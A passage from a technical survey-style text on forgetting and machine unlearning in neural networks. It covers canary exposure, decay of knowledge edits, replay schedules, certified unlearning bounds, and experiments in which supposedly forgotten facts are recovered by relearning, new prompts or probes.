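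For speech and language models, the researchers planted canaries, invented examples drawn at random from a large set of similar ones. They ranked all the possible canaries by the model's loss and computed

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

With 16,384 possible canaries, for example, exposure is 14 if the true one has the lowest loss and 1 if it ranks in the middle. The researchers put 20 copies of each canary into a speech model's training data and removed them after 50,000 steps, when exposure was 14.0. Exposure fell to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a language model with 110 million parameters, canaries made of random tokens reached an exposure of only about 2 and returned to chance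 level within 10,000 steps.

Repetition and difficulty slowed forgetting the most. Examples seen just before the developers cut the learning rate tenfold also lasted longer than examples seen just after, because the later steps were too small to overwrite the earlier examples quickly.

These step counts are a poor guide to current language models. Many of those models are thousands of times larger, and *Memorization Without Overfitting* found that larger models forgot more slowly. That study counted text as remembered only if the model could reproduce it exactly, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that membership inference can detect traces of examples that a model no longer reproduces.

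### Traces that remain

Some traces never fade, however long training continues. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into k groups by placing k centres and assigning each point to the nearest one. Suppose the data cluster around 0, 10 and 20, and k is 2. The algorithm can group the middle cluster with the left one, which puts the centres at 5 and 20, or with the right one, which puts them at 0 and 15. Both arrangements are stable because the points near 10 are already assigned to their nearest centre.

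One unusual record in the middle cluster can lead the program to settle on one arrangement, which later data reinforce. In the researchers' version, an attacker could tell with 97 per cent accuracy from the final result whether the record had been present, even after the program had received more data.

Forgetting also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has all the other training data and knows the order in which it was used can rerun the training with and without an example and see which result matches the model. Against a small image classifier, this attack was 97 per cent accurate for examples from the fifth pass through the data, even after 95 passes. Attackers who did not know the order found the same examples steadily harder to detect as training continued, because the unknown order of the later data hid the trace that was still in the weights.

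Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for the simple task of estimating an average from random samples, an upper bound on any attacker's success falls in proportion to 1/k. They don't prove a similar bound for the neural networks in their experiments. Those networks passed a test against the best attacks known at the time, but unlearning requires every possible attack to fail.

### Confident answers that fade first

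A model's most confident answers do not necessarily last the longest without rehearsal, as shown by research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to insert a particular fact. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) inserted 50 false facts into the language model GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts it already knew. They then fine-tuned the model on other material, after filtering out texts that shared keywords with the facts.

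The editing method ROME gave the new answers an average probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the original facts. Yet the edited facts disappeared sooner during fine-tuning. Editing had already made the model lose about a fifth of the original facts, but fine-tuning had little further effect on them.

In one case, the unedited model assigned a probability of 26 per cent to Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Editing raised the false answer, Apple, to 99 per cent. Apple had fallen to 30 per cent after less than half a pass through the new training data, and to 5 per cent after 1.2 passes. By then the most likely answer was Intel, which nobody had trained the model to give. When an edit was lost, the model usually switched to a related term like this one and rarely returned to its original answer.

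A probability measures how strongly the present weights favour an answer, but it is a poor measure of how far the weights can move before the answer changes. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer than edited ones because the model learned them from many different sentences and stored them across many layers. The editing method ROME writes a fact into one layer using one phrasing. Edits made with another method, MALMEN, lasted about as well as original facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning, so not all edits are equally fragile.

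In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA and DoRA, which need less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and DoRA is a variant of it. The table shows the average fall in the edits' success rate on one set of questions, as a share of the rate before fine-tuning.

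| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5% | 19–24% |
| GPT2-XL | 35% | 42–45% |
| Llama 2 | 74% | 20–26% |
| Average | 38% | 29–30% |

Full fine-tuning removed more edits in Llama 2 but fewer in the other two models. It removed more on average only because of the Llama 2 result, so a developer who wanted to erase an unwanted edit, or keep a useful one, could not choose a method from the average alone.

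The two studies also disagree about whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning protects the edits. Wen and Zhang found that edits in an early layer survived as well as original facts if fine-tuning changed only the last few layers. Cheng and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2, all of which worked at first. Fine-tuning every layer left 91 per cent working, but fine-tuning only the layers without edits left 60 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, which disrupts facts that depend on several layers together. Freezing the edited layers may therefore protect an edit confined to one layer but harm one spread across several.

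### Rehearsal and its timing

Developers who want a model to keep old knowledge usually rehearse it. In replay, they save a small sample of earlier training examples and mix it into later training. Each replayed example pulls the weights back toward the old answers, which may also help the model retain other old examples that rely on the same weights.

Replay schedules usually count training steps, but a step can change a model a lot or hardly at all. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, measure time by how far the weights have moved:

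τ_t = ‖θ_1 − θ_0‖ + ‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + … + ‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖

Here θ_t is the set of trainable weights after step t, and the clock restarts with each new task. A "day" is the distance the weights cover in the first 24 steps. Replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, a schedule borrowed from human learning. For example, if the first 24 steps cover a distance of 12, replay starts when the total distance reaches 12, 24, 48, 84 and 180. In the experiments, day 7 fell between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task.

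During replay, FOREVER also penalises movement away from the weights saved at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when recent steps have been large compared with those at the start of the task.

Feng and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 15 language tasks, one after another, keeping 2 per cent of each task's data for replay. Its average final score was 8.2 with no replay, 34.7 with replay at fixed intervals and 42.1 with FOREVER. When trained on all the tasks together, it scored 48.2. They then compared schedules with equal amounts of replay, in a single task order.

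| Days on which replay takes place | Final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Widest gaps first | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Replay worked best when it was frequent early on and the gaps then widened. The sequence based on human memory had no clear advantage over simple doubling, which led to slightly less forgetting. Measuring time by weight change rather than step count also helped, raising the final score from 41.3 to 42.5. But weight change is only a proxy for forgetting, because a large change can leave an old task unharmed and a small one can harm it badly.

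Rehearsal can undermine a deletion request. If Hale's interview remains in the replay sample, the model will keep relearning it even after the developer removes it from the main training data. Copies and close paraphrases elsewhere in the data have the same effect.

### Neglect as a method of unlearning

A developer can also use lack of rehearsal deliberately, by fine-tuning a model on the retain set until it forgets the rest of its training data. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) defines two simple versions, both of which freeze all but the last k layers. CF-k (catastrophically forgetting the last k layers) continues training those layers on the retain set. EU-k (exact unlearning of the last k layers) resets them to random values before training them on the retain set.

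They tested both on a small five-class image classifier, trying to make it unlearn one class entirely. The table shows how often the classifier still assigned the deleted label to images of that class.

| Method | Images from the forget set | New images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | 97.3% | – |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 4.4 s |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 5.2 s |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 9.4 s |
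| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 10.8 s |
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3 s |

CF-10 removed most of the effect in less than half the time full retraining took. EU-10 came close to the retrained model but took only an eighth less time than full retraining.

Goel and colleagues devised the interclass confusion test, which is harder than deleting a whole class. They swapped the labels on some of the training images of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, then asked each method to unlearn the mislabelled images and counted how often the model still confused the two classes. On the class-deletion test, retraining only the last layer of a 110-layer network looked as good as retraining the whole network, but on the confusion test much of the confusion remained, even on new images. The frozen layers had also learned from the mislabelled images, and neither CF-k nor EU-k changes those layers.

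The test also shows why fine-tuning on the retain set can teach a model something new, which erasing information cannot do. If half the cats and dogs have swapped labels, the original model never learns to tell them apart. A model retrained on the correct half does, so successful unlearning has to teach the original model this distinction. For equal k, CF-k removed nearly as much confusion as EU-k in about half the time. Goel and colleagues offer both as baselines and do not expect either to be a gold standard.

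### When the gap shrinks at every step

For some simpler models, neglect comes with a mathematical guarantee. Consider a model with one weight θ, whose loss is a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at θ*:

L(θ) = (a/2)(θ − θ*)²

The slope is a(θ − θ*), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ_new = θ − ηa(θ − θ*)

Now take two copies of the model, one of which has trained on Hale's interview. Their weights are θ and θ′, and from here on both train on the same other data. Subtracting one update from the other gives

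θ_new − θ′_new = (1 − ηa)(θ − θ′)

If ηa is 0.05, each step multiplies the gap by 0.95, so about 1 per cent of it remains after 90 steps (0.95^90). The equation for the gap no longer contains the lowest point θ*, so the gap shrinks at the same rate even if the data change from step to step, as long as both copies see the same data and the curvature a stays the same.

A gap of 1 per cent can still reveal that the interview was used in training, as the attack that reran the training showed, so the developer adds random noise to the weights. Suppose that training on the interview moved the weights by 0.1, so that 90 steps later the gap is 0.001. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, even an attacker who knows both copies' exact weights before the noise was added can pick the right copy only 52 per cent of the time. Without the 90 steps, the same protection would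 require a hundred times as much noise, which could ruin the model.

Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, call this passive unlearning. In their method, a model keeps learning from a stream of data as usual and adds noise only when a deletion request arrives. The noise is proportional to

γ^ℓ · Δ

where Δ is the most that one training step can move the weights, γ is the factor by which each later step shrinks the gap, and ℓ is the number of steps since the model used the record. Older records need less noise. The guarantee covers everything the model outputs after the deletion, and it takes no extra training.

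Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add noise at every step instead. They measure how easily an attacker could distinguish the two models with the Rényi divergence D, which is zero when the models have identical distributions:

D ≤ (αZ² / 2σ²) · γ^(2K)

Here Z is the largest possible gap at the start of unlearning, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, K is the number of steps on the remaining data, and α is a parameter of the measure. The bound depends on the square of the gap, so 90 steps at γ = 0.95 reduce the bound to about a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

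The formula also covers a record that the model saw on every pass through the data. Each pass adds up to Δ to the gap, while the earlier contributions shrink. With s steps per pass, the total cannot exceed Δ / (1 − γ^s), however many passes there were. For s = 20 and γ = 0.95, this limit is 1.56Δ.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on simple classifiers, including one that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. They deleted 100 records one after another and reached accuracy similar to that of earlier certified methods, using 2 to 10 per cent of the computation.

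### Why deep networks break the argument

The guarantee requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount m in every direction. The loss must also be smooth, so that its slope does not change too abruptly, and the learning rate η must be small enough that the steps do not overshoot. Under these conditions, Chien and colleagues obtain γ = 1 − ηm.

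If the loss is convex but flat in some directions, m is zero and γ is 1. The gap does not shrink, and only the accumulating noise hides it. The bound falls in proportion to 1/K, and the starting gap can grow with the length of the original training.

The loss of a deep network is non-convex, with hills as well as valleys, and its curvature is negative near the top of a hill. In the one-weight example, negative curvature would change the factor from 0.95 to 1.05, and the gap would become about 80 times larger after 90 steps. Two copies that start close together can also end up in different valleys and stay there, much as the k-means program settled into one arrangement.

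*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by the same researchers, extends the guarantee to non-convex losses in theory. With noise added at every step, the distribution of the model's weights eventually settles into a form that doesn't depend on where training began. But the formula for how long this takes contains constants that nobody can yet calculate precisely for non-convex losses, so the experiments used only logistic regression, which has a convex loss.

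Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss altogether. They point out that ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set offers no formal guarantee, and they control the gap by clipping, which means scaling a list of numbers down whenever its overall length exceeds a limit. In one version of the method, they first clip the model's weights to length C₀, so that any two models start at most 2C₀ apart. At each step they also clip the gradient to length C₁, pull all the weights toward zero with strength λ, and add noise. Leaving aside the noise, the gap obeys

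new gap ≤ (1 − ηλ) · old gap + 2ηC₁

The pull toward zero shrinks the gap, and clipping limits how much the two models' gradients can widen it. In one experiment, C₀ was 20, C₁ was 10, η was 0.01 and λ was 50. The gap was therefore at most 40 at the start. At each step, the pull halved the gap and the gradients added at most 0.2, so after ten steps it was at most 0.44. More steps cannot bring this bound below 0.4, so the noise has to mask the remaining gap.

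This treatment also damages the rest of the model's knowledge. In that experiment, 30 steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero. Ordinary training on the retain set then restored it, and within about one pass through the data the classifier was more accurate than a model retrained from scratch. The extra training does not weaken the guarantee, because it does not use the forget set.

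The method needed modestly fewer passes than retraining. Koloskova and colleagues unlearned a random tenth of the data from an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters. Their method then needed 10 passes to reach 40 per cent accuracy and 23 to reach 50, while retraining needed 18 and 30. They also applied it to three new layers on top of a larger network pretrained on public images. There it reached 60 per cent accuracy on a harder task in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

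The guarantee also differs slightly from the usual retrain standard, because it compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set but went through the same clipping and noise. That model contains no information about the deleted data, so the comparison still protects Hale. A greater difficulty is that the method becomes harder to use as the number of parameters grows, and language models have billions.

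### When a developer can rely on neglect

Ceasing to train on a record counts as unlearning when the developer can put a limit on the remaining gap between the model and one that never saw the record, and add enough noise to hide that gap. For a strongly convex model, the developer needs to know the shrinkage factor, the largest effect of a single training step, and how many steps have passed since the model last used the record. The count restarts if the model trains on a copy left in the training data or the replay sample. The guarantee does not cover versions of the model saved before the deletion, so the developer would have to delete those too.

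Ordinary training of a large language model provides no such limit. If Hale's interview appeared once, early in a long training run, its influence may well be too faint for any known attack to detect. The developer could test this with membership inference, but should report a negative result as a failure to detect the interview rather than as proof of unlearning. Even that weaker claim would be hard to support if many websites had copied the interview, or if the model had trained on it shortly before release.

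## Recovering beliefs lost in ordinary training

Later training can stop a model from giving a fact in its answers without removing the fact from its weights. The usual evidence is quick recovery, in which a model fails a question, receives a little more training and then answers correctly. Quick recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept the fact, because the extra training may have taught it again. Experiments differ in how well they rule this out. Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed.

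### Savings and spontaneous recovery

Ebbinghaus's relearning method can detect memories that a recall test misses. Someone who cannot recite any of a list a day after learning it may still relearn it in two thirds of the original time. According to Zhou, later psychologists also used this saving in time to detect memories of items that people no longer recognised.

*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes the same effect in conditioning. Suppose an animal has learned to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air. If it hears the tone alone many times, it stops blinking, which psychologists call extinction. When the puffs resume, it relearns the response faster than it first learned it, so extinction cannot have erased the whole memory. One explanation is that the animal keeps the first memory and adds a second one, that the tone is now harmless.

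A change that has been made and reversed is not always faster to make again. When researchers strengthen the connections between neurons by stimulating them, reverse the change, and then strengthen the same connections again, the second strengthening takes as long as the first. Savings, the faster relearning of something forgotten, therefore need an explanation, and the obvious one is that some of the memory survived.

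Psychology also had a hypothesis called unlearning, which concerned accidental loss rather than deliberate removal. In 1940 Melton and Irwin proposed that learning a second list weakens people's memory of the first, much as extinction weakens a conditioned response. Pavlov had found that an extinguished response often returns after a rest without any new training, which is known as spontaneous recovery. If unlearning worked like extinction, items from the first list should also return with time. Some later experiments found a partial return, and others found none.

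If a learner recovered lost items after a rest, that would be strong evidence that they were still stored, because nothing could have retaught them. A language model cannot recover this way because its weights do not change when it is not being trained. The nearest equivalent is recovery during training on other material. Palit and colleagues observed this when a collapse reversed without any replay of the old facts.

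### The argument from quick recovery

The argument that quick recovery shows storage needs four premises:

1. The model once learned the fact but now fails the usual questions about it.
2. After recovery training or a new prompt, it answers correctly.
3. A comparison model that never learned the fact would fail after the same treatment, or would need more of it.
4. Nothing else about the two models explains the difference.

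If all four hold, some effect of the original learning was still in the weights when the model failed.

The main objection is that the recovery training itself teaches the belief, which challenges the comparison in the third premise. Researchers can answer this by testing only facts that the recovery training leaves out, or by including the tested fact and measuring relearning savings.

Ruling out other explanations for the difference is harder. A good comparison model for Hale's birthplace must be trained on the same names without the link between them, and must have the same practice with questions about birthplaces.

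Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the model believed the fact all along, because stored information that doesn't affect what an agent says or does is not a belief in the operational sense. The surviving trace may also be too incomplete to produce the right answer alone, even if it makes that answer easier to learn.

### Relearning some associations restores others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tested whether a network could recover associations left out of its retraining. They taught a small network 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits, then damaged these by training it on five new ones. Next they retrained it on either 50 or 10 of the original 100. Early in retraining, the omitted associations improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when only ten were retrained. Because the strings were random,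 those ten contained no information about the other 90.

Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association depends on many weights, and retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back toward their old values. A two-weight network shows how this can help an association left out of the retraining.

Take the two inputs from the earlier example of interference, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. Suppose the network answers both correctly until something shifts its weights by (0.5, 0.5). The answer to a is now wrong by 0.5, and the answer to b by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Relearning b moves the weights along b until the error on b is gone, which leaves a shift of

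(0.5, 0.5) − 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.08, −0.06)

The answer to a is now wrong by only 0.08, although the network did not retrain on a.

Relearning b can also increase the error on a. If the original shift is (0.5, −0.5), the answer to a is again wrong by 0.5, and the answer to b by −0.1. Relearning b changes the shift to (0.56, −0.42), which raises the error on a to 0.56.

Averaged over these two cases, the squared error on a falls from 0.25 to 0.16, or by 36 per cent. The average is the same for any two perpendicular shifts of equal length, so 36 per cent is also the expected reduction after a random shift. For inputs of length 1 with an overlap of c, the general rule is

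expected squared error on a after relearning b = (1 − c²) × expected squared error before

With no overlap, relearning b does nothing for a.

Relearning b gives the network information about the damage to its weights, but not about the correct answer to a. Undoing the damage helps a because the two associations share weights, but the network can return to the right answer only if its weights still hold most of what it learned about a.

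Overlaps add up when a network retrains on many associations. Hinton and Plaut calculated the effect for a simple network whose inputs are random zeros and ones. Each retrained association gives any other, on average, a quarter of the improvement it gives itself. If the network retrains on 50 of 100 associations, the initial improvement in each one left out, as a share of the improvement in each one retrained, should be

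(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

This agreed well with their simulations. The benefit to the other associations shrinks as retraining continues.

Hinton and Plaut wanted to use the effect to restore old memories temporarily. They gave each connection a second, "fast" weight that learned quickly and decayed toward zero. Retraining the network on a few old associations set the fast weights to values that cancelled the damage from later learning. This restored the whole old set. Once the fast weights had decayed, the newer associations returned.

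Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved more general results for linear networks disturbed at random. Relearning some associations is more likely than not to improve the others. In a network with at least as many weights as associations, relearning n₂ associations should on average remove a fraction n₂/n of the squared error on the rest, where n is the number of weights. For example, relearning 90 of 100 associations removes 90 per cent of the expected error on the other ten in a network with 100 weights, but only 9 per cent in a network with 1,000.

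They also prove that training on new associations of the same kind brings back less of the old material, on average, than relearning part of it does. This addresses the worry that any similar practice would have helped as much.

The theorems assume that every direction of damage is equally likely, whereas training on new data moves the weights in particular directions. Hinton and Plaut's simulation complements them because its damage came from real learning. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard, forgot some, and relearned a few. Their memory of the other positions improved too, but not every study of this kind has found the effect.

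### Old biographies after new ones

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same control with factual knowledge. They pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, covering six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

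In the first 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, and it later rose to about 20 per cent. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all the held-out questions correctly, and the copy from the end of training still answered 96 per cent of them correctly.

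The recovery training did not include the tested questions, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Instead it scored 96 per cent, on a test that required the whole answer to be right. The earlier drop to 10 per cent was measured on an easier test, which checked only the first token of each answer, so the difference in measures does not weaken the result.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a given kind of question. The first 150 steps of later training changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that these steps largely undid that training. Keeping the lower layers fixed during later training raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. The other methods they tried that didn't store old data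 reached at most 22 per cent.

The experiment shows that the weights still held most of the facts. It does not show that a brief reminder would have recovered them, because retraining on half of the old questions is a lot of training. Zheng and colleagues also report rebounds outside the synthetic data, including one in safety refusals. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a series of real tasks, its accuracy on some earlier tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and then rose again during later ones. However, real tasks can share knowledge, so the later tasks may have retaught some of what the model had lost.

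### Relearning one fact after three histories

When the recovery training includes the tested fact, the model may relearn it faster only because it has become a better learner. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught an image network ten tasks in turn, such as detecting whether a picture contains a red object, while continuing to train it on the earlier tasks. The more often the network had retrained on a task, the less training it needed to get back to 95 per cent accuracy. But from the third task on, it also learned new tasks faster and faster. Its faster relearning therefore reflects both memory of the particular task and general skill at tasks of that kind.

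Zhou designed an experiment to isolate memory of a single fact. It used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 576 invented facts, keeping 192 of them for the final tests. One was that the element of an entity called Myrorak is zoridium. Different copies of the model trained on different statements about it.

| History | First kind of statement | Second kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
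| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control copy saw both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never the link between them. The wrong copy practised answering the question about Myrorak's element with a different answer. The main test compared the learned and control histories, and a repeat of the experiment added the wrong history. Each fact took each role in some copy, so a fact that was unusually easy to learn could not favour one history.

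All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without rehearsal. After 100 steps, the learned copies had lost much of their advantage. Zhou then taught every copy the correct answer and tracked that answer's log-odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability among the eight possible answers to that kind of question. Zhou averaged the rise in L from its starting level at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings are the average rise for learned facts minus the average rise for control facts. Using the rise removes the direct effect of any difference in starting level.

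The savings averaged 0.177 nats (natural-log units), which means the odds of the correct answer grew by about 19 per cent more for learned facts than for control facts. The three training runs gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and each run's 95 per cent interval was above zero. The wrong history showed no advantage over the control, averaging a difference of −0.002. Practice with the question therefore does not appear to explain the savings, although the wrong answer might have cancelled a small benefit from practice.

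Zhou also converted the savings into training updates. Facts the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90 per cent, and earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update, or roughly 18 per cent. This estimate is less secure because the never-seen facts differed from the learned ones, and the interval included zero in one of the three runs. On these figures, an agent that updates its own weights could refresh a half-forgotten fact with slightly less training than a new fact needs.

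The forgetting in this experiment was only partial. After 100 steps, the learned copies were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the control copies, a larger gap than the savings. Zhou made two statistical adjustments for this head start, and the savings stayed positive in all three runs after both, but the adjustments can account only for the differences Zhou measured. A harsher procedure reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, but it damaged the model so badly that both the learned and control copies performed at chance.

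The savings measure fails when a model still knows a fact well. Before the stream of new facts began, savings were −4.89 nats because the learned copies had little room to improve. Between steps 50 and 250, savings stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21 nats while the learned copies' lead shrank and then partly returned, so how well the model answered did not indicate how much the earlier learning would help.

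All of this evidence comes from invented facts in one small model, with three training runs, and it doesn't show where in the weights the advantage lies. *Lost but not erased* (2026) examines this in speech models that had switched from one language to another and relearned the first with an advantage. The researchers swapped groups of layers between these models and comparison models, then repeated the relearning to see which layers carried the advantage.

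### Recovery through new prompts

Rewording a question does not change the model's weights, so the objection about retraining does not apply when the new wording brings back a lost answer. The tester still has to check that the new wording does not give the answer away. O'Neill and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which prompts restored lost abilities. Kotha and colleagues used prompts that looked less like the recent training data, and Sun and colleagues used partial explanations and even meaningless suffixes. Recovery with a meaningless suffix is better evidence that the ability was still there, because a partial explanation might help a model work out the answer afresh.

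O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of lost facts in the probabilities a model assigns. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one after another by repeating a statement of each. In 54 cases across three runs, the model later failed every test question about an earlier fact. In those cases, the statement of the fact still kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model often answered with the most recent fact instead, which suggests that new facts were interfering with old ones.

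However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover these facts. Their experiment also had no equivalent of Zhou's control history, so part of the remaining increase may come from familiarity with the names and wording.

Information may remain in a network even when no prompt has recovered it. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence, written partly with grammar rules that the fine-tuning had suppressed, but the networks completed it almost entirely with the permitted rules. Further training on the full grammar at that stage quickly restored most of the suppressed rules.

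### Recovery before a text returns

In *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024), models partly recovered a text before they trained on it again. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten steps on each article and going through the sequence five times.

In the second cycle, the model's loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had undone more than half of its forgetting. When the researchers shuffled the order in every cycle, the loss on the first article kept rising until the article returned. Larger models recovered more. For example, a model with 410 million parameters recovered far more than one with 160 million.

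Early evidence from Yang and colleagues suggests that the network comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways. If so, training on one partly restores the other, much as relearning b restored a in the two-weight network. The later articles could not simply have retaught the first one, because the articles had no systematic overlap in content and no two ever appeared together in the context window. The model also does not seem to have learned to anticipate what comes next, because training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it.

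This kind of recovery depends on repeating the training data in the same order, but developers usually shuffle it. Yang and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted the articles, not whether it could answer questions about them. Their result shows that a model can recover a forgotten text while training on other texts, but it gives little reason to expect this in an ordinary training run.

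### Losses that did not reverse

Sudden drops early in new training, such as the loss of the old biographies, reversed most fully. Slower losses were more lasting. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the early collapse partly reversed, but the erosion that followed did not. Zheng and colleagues' recovery training also restored slightly less at the end of training than near the beginning.

Luo and colleagues studied when recovery becomes difficult. Their artificial grammar has four levels of rules, from those that produce neighbouring tokens to one that joins the two halves of a sequence. They fine-tuned a network on half of the rules, then retrained copies from different stages on the full grammar. Copies taken soon after the other rules disappeared from the output relearned those at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Copies taken after the internal representations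 of the rules had broken down relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and the lower three levels more slowly.

That comparison used a single run, but a small model trained on English and French showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on English alone soon stopped it from writing French. At first, it could recover French immediately when French text returned to the training data, but this ability dropped sharply once its internal representations of French had deteriorated.

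Slow relearning does not by itself prove that information has been lost. The rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo their suppression. Relearning times at every level also began to rise while the representations were still intact. Comparing the fine-tuned network with a new one, however, favors claims of savings, because the fine-tuned network still knew the other half of the rules. A fairer comparison would be a network that had learned only that half.

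Facts that a knowledge edit has replaced can also remain in the weights. Wen and Zhang found that when an edit faded during ordinary training, the model seldom returned to its original answer. But O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Holmov and colleagues in which masking fewer than a tenth of the edited weights reversed more than 70 per cent of edits, so the original answers were evidently still recoverable.

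Training settings can determine whether a lost ability stays recoverable. When Luo and colleagues added a strong enough pull toward the original weights, the network kept its representations of the suppressed rules throughout fine-tuning. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, destroyed those representations sooner. In both cases the rules disappeared from the output just as quickly and stayed rare, so the output barely showed which network could still recover them.

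## Recovering information after unlearning

A model that stops answering a question after ordinary training often still holds the fact in its weights. The same can be true after unlearning, which deliberately suppresses the answer. Many benchmarks would miss this because they contain only plain questions. Harder tests have recovered at least some of the information from most of the unlearned models they covered.

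### What each kind of test can show

Testers can reword the question, read the model's internal activations, or train the model a little more and ask again. They can also wait for the developer's next update and repeat the original test.

| Test | What a recovery suggests | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questions | The weights still hold the answer | Lucky guesses, or hints in the new wording |
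| Reading activations | Some layers still carry the information | The model may make no use of it |
| Relearning on the forget set | The information is cheap to restore | The training teaches the facts again |
| Relearning on harmless data | The restored facts came from the weights | The data may contain clues to the answers |
| Later updates | The removal does not survive normal maintenance | The new data may include a copy of the deleted text |

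A failed attempt to recover information shows only that the wordings, layers or training data the tester tried did not work. As with ordinary forgetting, a successful recovery needs to be compared with results from a model that never saw the forget set. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds serious weaknesses in both prompting and retraining tests. One of the two principles it proposes is "minimal information injection", meaning that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests can obscure what an unlearned model would write in an open-ended answer.

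Researchers often read a network's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from these internal numbers. *Suppression is not Deletion* tests coding models after attempts to make them forget outdated library functions. Probes could still distinguish the outdated functions from the current ones. Distinguishing them takes less information than writing working code with the old functions, and a probe also learns from its own labelled examples. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the old functions would show how much of the probe's success comes from the unlearned model.

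### The fictional authors study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared standard scores with a recovery test. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used six methods to make the model unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of these authors.

Four of the methods change the weights: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalises the unwanted answers and rewards plausible alternatives. The other two, ICUL and SPUL, instead add material to the prompt to steer the model away from the answer.

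Forget quality, the main standard score, is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models behaved alike. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
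|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
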